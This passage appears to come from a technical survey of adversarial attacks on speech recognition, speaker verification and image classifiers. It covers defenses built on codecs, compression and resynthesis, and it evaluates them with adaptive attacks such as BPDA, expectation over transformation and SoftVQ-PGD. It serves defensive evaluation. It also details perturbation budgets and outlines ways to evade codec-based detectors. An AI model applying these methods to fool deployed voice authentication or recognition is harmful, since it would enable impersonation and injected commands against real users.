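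The rebuilt samples therefore differ greatly from the original ones, even when the words are the same. The identity gradient fails in this situation, as Hussain and colleagues found when they used it to attack the LPC detector. They capped the perturbation first at 2,000 and then at values up to 16,000, where it was louder than the speech. The detector still caught every example, and the transcripts of the rebuilt audio were no closer to the target phrase than before.

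A perturbation that large could replace the recording entirely, so the attack could only have failed because its search didn't find one that worked. It didn't even fool DeepSpeech on the untransformed recording, where about a third of the characters were still wrong, although a perturbation of 81 is normally enough. The misleading gradient from the LPC half of the loss had also disrupted optimization of the easier half, which covered the untransformed recording.

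Hussain and colleagues then wrote differentiable versions of both methods. Using the real transformation in the forward pass and the differentiable one in the backward pass, they broke the LPC detector with perturbations whose peak averaged 2,167. Testing with only the identity gradient would have suggested that no perturbation budget could defeat it.

The better attack still needed a perturbation more than 25 times as large as an attack on DeepSpeech alone, and at −15 to −17 dB a listener would hear it clearly. At a cap of 1,000, none of the rebuilt recordings produced the target phrase. The Mel detector was slightly harder to fool than the LPC detector. Even at the highest cap, only 31% of its rebuilt recordings gave the exact phrase, though the transcripts were close enough to it for the AUC to fall to 0.48.

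Loudness alone doesn't explain these results. Hussain and colleagues also scaled up perturbations computed against DeepSpeech without a defense, to peaks of 8,000, and the detectors still classified at least 97% of recordings correctly. To evade a detector, the attacker has to compute the perturbation for the transformation that detector uses.

Hussain and colleagues made the LPC test easier for attackers by fixing the random seed for the noise that drives the filter and giving them the seed. If the seed changed with every request, attackers would need expectation over transformation, and nobody has shown how much harder that would make attacking this defense.

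### Codecs in front of speaker recognition

Chen and colleagues tested the most codecs, but on speaker recognition, a different task. The system identifies who is talking, and the attacker wants it to name the wrong person. Their main model was ivector-PLDA, a statistical model from the Kaldi toolkit. With ten enrolled speakers, it correctly identified the speaker in 99.8% of 1,000 clean recordings. Their 22 transformations fall into groups based on the technique an adaptive attacker needs.

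| Technique | Transformations |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary gradients | average and median smoothing, downsampling, low-pass and band-pass filters |
| BPDA with the identity gradient | rounding, Opus, Speex, AMR, MP3 and AAC (each at constant and variable bitrate) |
| Expectation over transformation | added noise, eight kinds of feature compression |

Chen and colleagues ran the ordinary attacks before adapting them, and those results help in interpreting the adaptive ones. The table gives the share of attacked recordings for which the model still named the right speaker, so higher is better for the defender. The first attack looks for the quietest perturbation that works. The second, FAKEBOB, has no access to the model's weights, so it estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and it stops soon after it succeeds. PGD runs for 10 to 100 steps, and the last column shows the lowest accuracy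 in six runs. FAKEBOB and PGD both have a perturbation budget of 0.002.

| Codec | Clean speech | Quietest perturbation | FAKEBOB | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus | 88.6% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 14.1% |
| Speex | 93.8% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 6.6% |
| AMR | 96.8% | 94.8% | 94.2% | 6.4% |
| AAC, constant bitrate | 92.7% | 83.6% | 76.4% | 1.8% |
| MP3, constant bitrate | 96.4% | 87.6% | 71.1% | 0.0% |
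| AAC, variable bitrate | 99.8% | 89.7% | 34.6% | 0.0% |
| MP3, variable bitrate | 99.6% | 87.4% | 32.0% | 0.0% |

None of these attackers accounted for the codec. Constant-bitrate MP3 appears to be a good defense in the third column but useless in the last. Loudness doesn't explain the difference, since FAKEBOB and PGD perturbations had similar signal-to-noise ratios of 31 to 33 dB. A more likely reason is that PGD, unlike FAKEBOB, keeps increasing the margin after it has fooled the model.

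More PGD steps didn't always make the attack stronger. Accuracy with Opus compression was 14.1% after 20 steps but 23.3% after 100, probably because the longer attack overfits to the undefended model. An evaluation that used only the largest number of steps would have overestimated Opus's robustness.

The adaptive attacks worked better against variable-bitrate codecs than constant-bitrate ones. At a variable bitrate, BPDA with the identity gradient reduced accuracy under the quietest-perturbation attack by 70.1 points for AAC and 59.8 for MP3, while the signal-to-noise ratio fell by at most 4.1 dB. At a constant bitrate, the capped attacks with BPDA were no more effective than the ordinary ones. The uncapped attack succeeded, but its signal-to-noise ratio fell by about 20 dB for AAC and 18 dB for MP3. Chen and colleagues note that this is close to the 15 dB that Carlini and Wagner reported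 for MP3 on speech.

Chen and colleagues present the constant-bitrate codecs as defenses that BPDA cannot circumvent, in contrast to images, where the identity gradient beat every input transformation that researchers tried it on. This limit of BPDA doesn't make the codecs safe. Ordinary PGD, which ignores the defense, had already reduced accuracy to between 0% and 14.1% behind the same codecs, and an informed attacker can always submit the ordinary perturbation. If BPDA can't improve on that result, its search for a perturbation is failing.

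Chen and colleagues found the likely cause by measuring how far each transformation is from the identity. Rounding and the variable-bitrate codecs were much closer to it than the constant-bitrate codecs. The researchers suggest that compression shifts the speech slightly in time, and that aligning the two signals or using a better stand-in might repair the attack, but they tested neither.

The difference may also depend more on how much each codec discards than on whether its bitrate varies. The variable-bitrate codecs hardly affected accuracy on clean speech, which suggests that they compressed it lightly. Light compression keeps the waveform close to the original, so the identity gradient works and more of the perturbation remains.

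The ranking reverses when the attacker has no access to gradients. When FAKEBOB queried the model through the codec, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 23.1% for constant-bitrate AAC and from 71.1% to 54.2% for constant-bitrate MP3. The variable-bitrate codecs did better against this adaptive attack than against the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues think that a varying bitrate makes the model's output change too irregularly for FAKEBOB to estimate a gradient. An operator who tested codecs against only one type of attack could easily choose the wrong one.

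### Noise, and the value of tuning the attack

Added noise was the most effective waveform transformation against attackers who ignored the defense, with accuracy between 76% and 81% under PGD. Attackers with access to the model overcame it by using expectation over transformation. It still worked against FAKEBOB, because the noise makes that attack's gradient estimates unreliable. Chen and colleagues also criticize an earlier evaluation of added noise for leaving out expectation over transformation, an omission that made the noise look more protective than it is.

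They then combined transformations with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Their model, AudioNet, distinguishes 251 speakers. They had to leave out codecs because BPDA gave no useful gradients for training. Adversarial training alone raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 0% to 53.8%. Adding smoothing or downsampling lowered it to 43% to 44%, while adding feature compression, their own randomized method, raised it to 85.5%.

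Chen and colleagues tried to lower that last accuracy figure by tuning the attack. They varied the number of random draws that the attacker averages over from 1 to 300, the number of steps from 1 to 200, and the step size from a fifth to a hundredth of the budget. On 1,000 of the test recordings, accuracy stopped falling at 60.6%, with 275 draws, 100 steps and a step size of a twentieth of the budget. The same tuning brought adversarial training alone down to 47.0%. The default settings had therefore overstated the advantage of feature compression, which was 13.6 points under the tuned attack rather than 32.

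The tuned attack also needs more computation, running the model 27,500 times per recording, compared with 100 times without feature compression. But when the attacker could make the perturbation louder without a cap, the success rate still reached nearly 100%, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6 dB.

### Which results to believe

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense works unless the attacker has tried several surrogates, step sizes and budgets. The attack requirements in the next table are therefore upper limits, since a better attack might need less. The loudness figures come from peak levels, except those of Chen and colleagues, which come from signal-to-noise ratios.

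| Outcome | Defense | Extra loudness for the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defeat at little cost | Filtering (Hussain and colleagues) | 1 dB |
| | Variable-bitrate MP3 and AAC, speakers (Chen and colleagues) | up to 4 dB |
| Defeat with a louder perturbation | Rounding | 9 dB (Hussain and colleagues), 25–26 dB (Yang and colleagues) |
| | Smoothing (Yang and colleagues) | 10–12 dB |
| | Downsampling | 13 dB (Hussain and colleagues), 15 dB (Yang and colleagues) |
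| | MP3, speech (*Audio Adversarial Examples*) | 15 dB |
| | Constant-bitrate MP3 and AAC, speakers (Chen and colleagues) | 18–20 dB |
| | LPC and Mel inversion (Hussain and colleagues) | 29–30 dB |
| Resistance within the tested budget | LPC and Mel inversion, peaks up to 1,000 (Hussain and colleagues) | – |
| | Feature compression with adversarial training, budget 0.002 (Chen and colleagues) | – |

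The result for feature compression is the best supported, because attack tuning continued until more effort brought no further gain. But it covers one model and one family of attacks, and much of the protection comes from adversarial training.

Hussain and colleagues did more than most to break their own defense. They replaced the identity gradient when it failed and raised the cap until the detector broke. But they report only one number of steps, one learning rate and equal weights for the two losses, and they don't mention restarting the attack from different points. All their adaptive attacks were also targeted, although the untargeted perturbation had been the hardest to detect. So there is moderate evidence that Mel inversion withstands adaptive attacks at a peak of 1,000 when they aim for an exact command, and no evidence for attacks that only aim to garble the transcript.

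The constant-bitrate codecs don't belong in the last group of the table. The only adaptive gradient attack on them used a stand-in that Chen and colleagues themselves consider too inaccurate, and the ordinary attack was already effective against them.

When a defense forces attackers to use louder perturbations, how much protection this gives depends on whether anyone is listening. Having to use a perturbation at −15 dB hinders an attacker who wants to play a hidden command in a room full of people, but not one who uploads a file to an automatic service that no person monitors.

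## Neural codec resynthesis in front of speech recognizers

The hardest of WaveGuard's transformations to attack were the two that rebuild speech from a short description. A neural codec does the same, but it learns from data what the description should contain. Prescott and colleagues tested how well this protects a recognizer by placing EnCodec, DAC and Mimi in front of the base version of Whisper and in front of wav2vec 2.0. They used read speech from LibriSpeech's test-clean set and varied the RVQ depth. All their attacks are untargeted, so a higher WER means a more successful attack.

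### An attacker who ignores the codec

In the first test, the attacker ran PGD against the recognizer alone, and the codec then processed the result. With a budget of ε = 0.001, Whisper's WER was as follows.

| In front of Whisper | WER under attack |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 38.46% |
| Opus | 19.22% |
| EnCodec | 10.53% |
| Mimi | 8.94% |

Whisper's WER on clean speech without a codec is 5.25%, so Mimi removed almost nine tenths of the errors the attack added. The neural codecs also had the lowest error rates with wav2vec 2.0, where the attack does much less damage to begin with. They also beat MP3, although MP3 had a higher bitrate (8 kbps, its minimum, against about 4.5 kbps).

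Prescott and colleagues matched the bitrates, so they conclude that bitrate alone cannot explain the advantage over Opus. But Opus barely works at 4.5 kbps, and its output scored worse on their quality measure. Some of its 19.22% error rate may therefore come from errors that Opus causes on any recording, attacked or not.

The results also depend on RVQ depth, since a codec with fewer codebooks discards more of the perturbation but also more of the speech. In several of the settings that Prescott and colleagues tried, the WER was lowest at an intermediate depth and rose on both sides.

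### An attacker who copies the gradient across the codec

The second attack accounts for the codec by combining BPDA, using the identity gradient, with expectation over transformation, though the averaging should make little difference for a codec at a fixed depth. EnCodec and DAC used 6 codebooks and Mimi used 32. Each cell gives the WER for Whisper, then for wav2vec 2.0.

| Transformation | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
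| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MP3 | 59.15% / 21.50% | 104.69% / 24.15% | 107.46% / 30.14% |
| Opus | 21.87% / 21.85% | 32.57% / 29.94% | 55.08% / 46.97% |
| EnCodec | 7.10% / 6.93% | 11.15% / 10.01% | 24.66% / 18.84% |
| DAC | 7.03% / 5.66% | 8.70% / 7.76% | 16.09% / 14.23% |
| Mimi | 7.04% / 5.22% | 10.77% / 7.81% | 23.15% / 13.52% |

Taken at face value, these results strongly favor neural codecs. At ε = 0.005, PGD raises undefended Whisper's WER to 76.78%. With EnCodec in front of Whisper, an attacker who knows about the codec reaches only 7.10%.

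That figure is suspiciously good, though. With EnCodec in place, the attacker who ignored the codec reached 10.53% with a budget of 0.001. The attacker who knew about the codec did less damage with five times that budget, and could have done better by submitting the first attacker's file. Neither the extra knowledge nor the extra budget made the attack stronger, and each of these failures is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

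Mimi shows the same pattern, with 8.94% for the uninformed attacker and 7.04% for the informed one. Opus nearly fits it, as its WER rose only from 19.22% to 21.87% when the attacker gained both knowledge of the codec and five times the budget. The same increase in budget doubled the error rate of an undefended Whisper.

The two tests used different numbers of utterances. That could explain part of the gap for EnCodec, but probably not all of it, since the 95% confidence interval around 7.10% extends only to 8.10%.

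In the table, the attack gets stronger as its budget grows, so an evaluator who looked only there would see nothing wrong. But some of the added strength may come from louder noise rather than a better search. At ε = 0.02 the perturbation is clearly audible, and a codec may rebuild a noisy recording badly whatever the direction of the noise.

The comparison with MP3 is also misleading, because the identity gradient approximates MP3 better than it approximates a neural codec. The table therefore partly ranks the transformations by how badly the identity gradient approximates them, and DAC's lead over MP3 may be weak evidence of which one an attacker with better gradients would find harder.

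Prescott and colleagues checked the search directly by tracking how much each attack increased the loss it optimizes. The identity-gradient attack increased it only modestly, even at the larger budgets. They therefore treat its error rates as the result of one particular attack, not as an estimate of the codecs' robustness.

### Softening the quantizer

Their third attack, SoftVQ-PGD, computes gradients through the codec's encoder and decoder and replaces the quantizer between them with a softened version. The table compares the outputs of a real and a softened quantizer for the codebook {−1, 0, 1} at a temperature of τ = 0.1.

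| Input | Real quantizer | Softened quantizer | Identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.53 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The softened output has a slope of nearly 5 between 0.48 and 0.53 and a slope below 0.1 between 0.20 and 0.25. The identity gradient uses a slope of 1 in both ranges.

The choice of quantizer gradient matters even though PGD uses only the sign of each sample's gradient. One audio sample influences several of the encoder's output vectors, and the gradient contributions from those vectors may have opposite signs. The softened quantizer gives more weight to vectors that are close to switching codes, so they tend to determine the overall sign. With the identity gradient, a vector far from any boundary can outweigh one that is about to cross a boundary.

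SoftVQ-PGD moved its objective much further than the identity-gradient attack did, for both recognizers. The transcripts also got worse, which was not guaranteed because the attack optimizes against a softened version of the codec. At ε = 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD generally produced the highest WER of the three attacks, with a large lead at the shallow and intermediate depths where the codecs had looked best against the other two.

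The U-shaped curve mostly disappeared under SoftVQ-PGD. The WER often fell or leveled off as the number of codebooks grew, with exceptions such as DAC in front of Whisper. The best depth against an attacker who ignores the codec is therefore not a property of residual quantization, and an operator who chose that depth would suffer much more damage from a better attack.

### Why deeper codecs look safer against this attack

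The softened attack itself probably gets weaker as the codec gets deeper, so the new curves don't show that more codebooks make a recognizer safer. A deeper codec copies its input more closely, including the perturbation, which is why the uninformed attack did more damage at large depths.

For example, with a second codebook, {−0.3, 0, 0.3}, the real two-stage quantizer turns 0.48 into 0.3 and 0.53 into 0.7. The softened version, still with τ = 0.1 at both stages, gives about 0.46 and 0.55, so the second stage has lowered its slope from nearly 5 to about 1.8. The entries of the second codebook are so close together that, at this temperature, the weighted average blends them instead of settling near one. It mostly adds back what the first stage left over, which moves the sum toward the input. As stages are added, the softened quantizer approaches the identity.

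The later stages also receive the wrong remainders. For an input of 0.48, the real first stage passes on 0.48, while the softened one passes on 0.08. A similar error occurs at every stage, and Mimi at full depth has 32 codebooks.

A stronger attacker could use a lower temperature for the later codebooks, whose entries are usually closer together, and fit the temperature to each codec. Prescott and colleagues used one untuned schedule for all three codecs, although the vectors inside them differ greatly in scale. Comparisons between codecs under SoftVQ-PGD are therefore especially uncertain, since one codec may look stronger only because the temperature suits it less.

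### How the conclusion changed

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Prescott and colleagues reported that the gains from neural codecs persist under adaptive attack. In the revised abstract, they write that the identity-gradient attack can overestimate robustness and that SoftVQ-PGD "largely removes the intermediate-depth advantage", but they still hold that neural codecs can help under specific threat models.

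Something similar happened on a larger scale with input transformations for images. Outside researchers found that the identity gradient was enough to break those defenses. With neural codecs, the identity gradient made the defense look strong, and the researchers who first reported the gains also reported the stronger attack.

The results cover only untargeted attacks, so they show how easily an attacker can garble a transcript but not how easily one can insert a chosen command. Both recognizers are small by current standards. The base version of Whisper has about 74 million parameters, roughly a twentieth of the largest version. The test speech is clean, read English. Every attack limits how much each audio sample can change, so louder changes confined to a few moments or frequencies remain untested.

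If an untuned attack already does much more harm than one using the identity gradient, the low error rates in the earlier table can't be evidence of robustness. The codec may still offer some protection, because a perturbation that has to survive 4.5 kbps resynthesis may well need to be larger than one that doesn't, as it did for Mel and LPC inversion. Attacks with a fixed, untuned schedule can't show how much larger it needs to be.

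### Codecs as detectors in speaker verification

An operator can also use a neural codec the way WaveGuard uses its transformations, to check whether a recording behaves differently after resynthesis. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, tried this on systems that decide whether a voice belongs to a claimed person. (They are a different group from the Chen, Zhao and colleagues who attacked codecs in front of speaker recognition.)

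A speaker verification system compares a test recording with one that the claimed speaker enrolled earlier, computes a similarity score s, and accepts the speaker if s is high enough. The detector passes the test recording through a codec, computes a second score s′, and flags the recording if |s − s′| exceeds a threshold. The operator can set the threshold using only genuine recordings and a tolerable false alarm rate, without examples of attacks.

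The attack is the basic iterative method, which works much like PGD. It raises the score for two recordings of different people, so that the system accepts an impostor, and lowers the score for two recordings of the same person. The main budget is ε = 10, presumably in steps of a 16-bit recording, or about 0.0003 of full amplitude. That is a third of the smallest budget in the tests on Whisper.

Chen, Du and colleagues compared 15 variants of six codecs. The table shows the share of adversarial recordings that some of them detected at two false alarm rates.

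| Codec | Bitrate | Codebooks | Caught, 5% false alarms | Caught, 0.1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAC, 16 kHz | 6 kbps | 12 | 99.02% | 95.73% |
| DAC, 24 kHz | 24 kbps | 32 | 98.10% | 95.84% |
| FunCodec, best variant | 16 kbps | 32 | 98.08% | 92.39% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4 kbps | 8 | 92.75% | 75.96% |
| AudioDec | 6.4 kbps | 8 | 82.41% | 53.26% |
| AcademiCodec, 16 kHz | 2 kbps | 4 | 83.17% | 52.43% |
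| EnCodec | 1.5 kbps | 2 | 48.52% | 14.87% |

The low false alarm rate is an improvement on the compression detectors for single words. If one recording in a thousand were adversarial, DAC with the stricter threshold would raise about one false alarm for every attack it caught. At a 5% false alarm rate, it would raise about 50.

The ranking mostly reflects how faithfully each codec copies genuine speech. DAC barely changes the score of a genuine recording, so even a moderate shift stands out. In the tests by Chen, Du and colleagues, the shifts were near zero for genuine recordings and centered on about 0.3 for adversarial ones. EnCodec with two codebooks changes the genuine scores so much that the two groups overlap. Its poor result is specific to that setting. An EnCodec detector among the earlier methods in the same paper caught 90.71% at the stricter threshold, although against a larger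 budget of 15, which makes attacks easier to catch.

Chen, Du and colleagues' results don't support their explanation of the method, which is that resynthesis keeps the essential information and discards the adversarial noise as redundant because people can't hear it. They also used the codecs to clean the audio and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers. An equal error rate above 50% means that the attack has reversed the scores.

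| Budget (16-bit steps) | No codec | Parallel WaveGAN | FunCodec, 16 kbps | DAC, 16 kHz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | 2.88% | 3.39% | 3.45% | 3.32% |
| 5 | 74.05% | 30.37% | 27.93% | 15.84% |
| 10 | 90.57% | 52.20% | 50.97% | 29.31% |
| 15 | 95.65% | 65.75% | 66.16% | 40.75% |

Parallel WaveGAN, a vocoder network that turns a spectrogram back into a waveform, was the basis of the best earlier single-model detector. After DAC resynthesis, the equal error rate at a budget of 10 is still about nine times the clean rate, so much of the perturbation's effect survives. The detector works anyway because it needs only a change in the score, which can drop noticeably without changing the decision.

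This suggests two ways around the detector. The attacker could add the second score to the objective and raise s and s′ together, as Hussain and colleagues did against WaveGuard, with a softened quantizer to supply gradients through the codec. Or the attacker could stop as soon as the score crosses the acceptance threshold, so that resynthesis lowers it less. The detection rates weakly support this, since DAC at the stricter threshold caught 98.29% of attacks at a budget of 15 but 83.29% at a budget of 5.

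Chen, Du and colleagues tested neither, and every attack in their paper was designed without taking the detector into account. Three years earlier, *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021) had listed attackers who know the detection method as future work. The 95% detection rate, like Mimi's 8.94% in front of Whisper, therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know the codec is there.

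### What resynthesis costs on ordinary speech

In the cleaning experiment, DAC also raised the equal error rate on clean recordings from 2.88% to 3.32%, or about one more mistake in every 230 decisions. None of the codecs that Chen, Du and colleagues tried reduced the attack's effect without raising this error rate.

Under the weak adaptive attack of Prescott and colleagues at ε = 0.005, Whisper had a WER of about 7% behind each of the three neural codecs, compared with 5.25% on clean speech without a codec. An attack should not improve a transcript, so resynthesis of clean speech probably raises the WER by less than two points.

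Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, measured the effect of resynthesis on clean speech with a stronger recognizer, the large version of Whisper. They transcribed recordings from three collections before and after resynthesis and counted the characters that differed. The difference was 1% for DAC, 2% for EnCodec, 4% for Mimi and 21% for WavTokenizer, a codec with a single codebook. This comparison isolates the effect of the codec well, because any errors that Whisper makes on both versions cancel out.

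Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *UltraEval-Audio*, compared transcripts of resynthesized speech with the correct text, using the large Whisper model for English and Paraformer, a Chinese recognizer, for Mandarin. Gichamba and Busogi (2026), in *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs*, did the same for English with MMS-1B. Both English columns in the table give the WER on LibriSpeech's test-clean set, and the Mandarin column gives the character error rate on AISHELL-1, a corpus of read speech.

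| Codec | English, Whisper | English, MMS-1B | Mandarin, Paraformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAC, 24 kbps | – | 5.01% | – |
| EnCodec, 24 kHz | 4.32% | – | 13.95% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 1.96% | – | 2.82% |
| Mimi, 8 codebooks | 2.83% | 5.52% | 6.82% |
| WavTokenizer, 75 codes a second | 4.05% | 11.37% | 8.97% |
| WavTokenizer, 40 codes a second | 7.73% | 24.36% | 25.52% |

Neither study gives an error rate for the original recordings, so the table shows how the codecs differ but not how much each one raises the error rate. Going from 32 to 8 codebooks in Mimi adds less than a point in English but 4 points in Mandarin, and EnCodec's error rate is more than three times as high in Mandarin as in English. An operator who chose a codec and a number of codebooks based on English audiobooks could badly underestimate the loss of accuracy for other users.

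The recognizer also affects the WER. WavTokenizer at 40 codes a second gave a WER of 7.73% with Whisper in one study and 24.36% with MMS-1B in another, although the studies may have used different versions of the codec. Codec rankings also vary between studies. EnCodec did better than Mimi in Park and colleagues' measurements and much worse in Shi and colleagues', probably because the studies ran the codecs at different settings.

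How natural the rebuilt speech sounds is not enough to choose a codec. EnCodec scored 2.26 on an automatic naturalness rating, compared with 3.09 for the original recordings, yet it changed only 2% of the characters in the transcript. Two other codecs, XCodec2 and BigCodec, scored higher than the originals on some recordings. Park and colleagues attribute this to the decoders regenerating speech in the style of the clean recordings they trained on, which moves the output further from the input.

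Bitrate is also an imperfect guide. Gichamba and Busogi trained versions of DAC that produce fewer frames a second. At 6.25 frames a second, the WER was 107.4% when training used clips of 0.38 seconds. Those clips hold only two frames at that rate, so the decoder never learned to join frames together. With clips of 19 frames, the same design at the same bitrate reached 15.37%. A codec that damages speech because its training clips were too short would also score badly in any test as a defense, for reasons unrelated to adversarial perturbations.

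These figures all come from clean recordings, and real calls are noisier. When Park and colleagues added noise as loud as the speech, at least 66% of the codes in the sequence they analyzed changed on average, for every codec. Noise that loud is an extreme case, but the result shows that codecs don't filter out everything that isn't speech. An operator can't use clean-speech figures to predict how a codec will affect recognition of callers on a busy street.

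### Genuine speech that looks fake

Resynthesis can also interfere with deepfake detection. Many speech generators produce codec codes and use the codec's decoder to turn them into sound, so generated speech and resynthesized genuine speech go through the same last step. Researchers have therefore trained deepfake detectors on real recordings that were passed through a codec and labeled fake, as a substitute for the output of generators they can't access. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) examines whether such recordings should count as genuine or fake, since either label could be reasonable depending on why somebody ran the codec.

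In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) applied seven neural codecs to three collections of real and fake speech, kept the original labels, and ran seven existing detectors on the result. The table gives the equal error rates of four of the detectors on one of the collections, ASVspoof 2019.

| Detector | Trained on resynthesized speech as fake | Original audio | After DAC | After Mimi | Average, seven codecs |
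| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AASIST | no | 0.83% | 1.62% | 3.02% | 7.54% |
| XLS-R-SLS | no | 0.24% | 0.52% | 1.14% | 6.21% |
| MMS-300M | yes | 0.69% | 15.72% | 34.23% | 29.47% |
| XLS-R-2B | yes | 0.15% | 10.25% | 30.02% | 30.23% |

The detector that was most accurate on the original audio had the highest average error rate after resynthesis. On another collection, FoR, resynthesis raised the equal error rate of XLS-R-2B from 1.01% to an average of 51.2%, about the same as guessing. Ordinary compression raises error rates comparably only at very low bitrates. On FoR, compression with a randomly chosen codec (MP3, AAC or Opus) raised the same detector's equal error rate to 35.67% at 12 kbps but left it at 1.06% at 96 kbps.

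In their abstract, Abdullah, Khan and Malik say that detectors often misclassify genuine compressed speech as fake. An equal error rate can't show this directly, because it also rises when detectors accept fake speech as genuine, and the codecs had processed the fakes too. In the results section they say, more cautiously, that the figures are consistent with such mistakes. The gap between the two kinds of training supports their interpretation, since a detector that has learned to treat codec artifacts as a sign of fake speech should make this mistake.

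They also trained their own detector to represent a recording and its resynthesized copy in nearly the same way. Compared with the same model without this training, the average equal error rate over the seven codecs fell from 41.93% to 9.82% on FoR, but hardly changed on a collection of recordings from the internet (23.53% to 23.44%). On the uncompressed recordings from that collection, it rose from 8.28% to 18.04%. The training also made the model worse at detecting fully generated speech in one of two further tests, where the equal error rate rose from 21.81% to 31.28%.

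A simpler remedy for an operator who runs both a codec and a deepfake detector is to give the detector the original recording and the recognizer the rebuilt one. This works as long as the rebuilt audio stays inside the system. If the operator stores it, or forwards it to a bank or a court, someone else's detector may receive a genuine caller's voice that contains the artifacts of a speech generator.

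## Evidence from learned image compression and diffusion purification

The attacks on speech codecs show that the identity gradient overstates the protection from resynthesis, but they don't show whether resynthesis removes any of the perturbation. Researchers have tested resynthesis on images with stronger attacks, and some of the protection survived. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) make the best case for removal in *Keep It Real*. They placed lossy codecs in front of two ImageNet classifiers, attacked the combination in six ways, and concluded that codecs with realistic output are much harder to attack.

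### Distortion and realism

Distortion is the average difference between each rebuilt image and its own original. Realism compares whole collections of images instead. Räber and colleagues define it as

R = −d(p_X̂, p_X)

where p_X is the distribution of natural images, p_X̂ is the distribution of rebuilt ones, and d is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Realism reaches its maximum of zero when the two distributions are the same. A decoder that ignored its input and returned random photographs would have perfect realism and terrible distortion.

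Codec training balances the two by minimizing

L = L_rate + λD − βR

where L_rate is the number of bits used, D is the distortion, and λ and β are weights. With a higher β, the decoder fills in plausible detail that the code doesn't contain, such as the texture of leaves. Räber and colleagues think this helps in two ways: the output stays close to the images that the classifier trained on, and the invented detail obscures the adversarial noise.

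Two of the codecs, CRDR and MRIC, have a β setting that changes realism while the rest of the network stays the same. Comparing Hyperprior with HiFiC isolates the effect of realism less well, because HiFiC changes the network design as well as adding a discriminator.

### Attacking the codecs

The table shows how many images a ResNet-50 classifier got right when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. The "trained imitation" is a small network that learned to copy the codec and supplied gradients in its place. For JPEG, "own gradient" means the gradient of a smooth approximation of JPEG, as in Shin and Song's attack.

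| Codec | Clean images | Attack ignores codec | Identity gradient | Trained imitation | Codec's own gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 18.70% | 5.19% | 8.72% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 40.00% | 17.98% | 16.43% |
| Hyperprior (low realism) | 78.73% | 48.76% | 10.94% | 0.98% | 78.84% |
| HiFiC (high realism) | 61.53% | 59.52% | 44.65% | 24.04% | 11.83% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 39.36% | 28.96% | 16.30% |
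| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 56.36% | 47.62% | 35.88% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 51.04% | – | – | 26.68% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 59.28% | – | – | 39.00% |

The table omits the remaining two attacks. One tried only to make the codec distort the image and did little damage. The other attacked a codec using gradients from the same codec at a different realism setting, which lowered CRDR's high-realism result slightly, to 34.50%.

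Under the strongest attack on each codec, raising CRDR's realism increased accuracy from 16.30% to 34.50%. The more realistic HiFiC reached 11.83%, compared with 0.98% for Hyperprior. Part of CRDR's gain is unrelated to attacks, because the classifier also recognizes clean images better at high realism (61.72% against 46.02%). But CRDR also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack at high realism, 56% instead of 35%.

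Most of these attacks ran for only 10 steps. When Räber and colleagues ran longer attacks with CRDR's own gradient on 5,000 images, accuracy fell much further.

| Steps | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high | 8/255, low | 8/255, high | 16/255, low | 16/255, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% | 3.84% | 13.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% | 0.38% | 2.54% |
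| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% | 0.26% | 1.30% |

At 400 steps, the more realistic setting still does better at every budget, but it loses more than two thirds of its clean accuracy at 4/255 and nearly all of it at 16/255. The 34.50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the accuracy that would remain against a patient attacker.

### Whether the codecs only hid their gradients

Hyperprior is an example of a codec with hidden gradients. An attack that used Hyperprior's gradient did no damage, while an attack that ignored the codec cut accuracy to 48.76%. Räber and colleagues found that replacing the gradient with random numbers gave about the same result as using the real one, so the real gradient was useless to the attacker.

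By contrast, CRDR's own gradient gives a stronger attack at 4/255 than the identity gradient or the trained imitation. More steps and larger budgets both help the attacker, and accuracy approaches zero at the largest budget. At 16/255, the trained imitation left 7.98% accuracy and CRDR's own gradient left 13.93%, but the imitation attack had 100 steps and the attack with CRDR's own gradient had 10. With 400 steps, CRDR's own gradient left only 1.30%.

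Räber and colleagues also measured how rough the loss surface is around attacked images, because a rough surface makes gradients less useful to an attacker. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. Greater realism didn't make the surface rougher, which is evidence against hidden gradients as the reason for the advantage of high realism. But the surface is about six times as rough with either setting as with the classifier alone, so CRDR probably does make gradients less useful to some extent.

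Two other results also suggest that a codec's exact gradients aren't the best guide for an attack. At 8/255, gradients from CRDR at a lower realism setting reduced accuracy with the high-realism codec to 21.18%, compared with 24.32% for the codec's own gradients. When the defense passed the image through CRDR several times, the best attack differentiated through fewer passes than the defense used. Räber and colleagues take this as a sign that some gradient masking remains.

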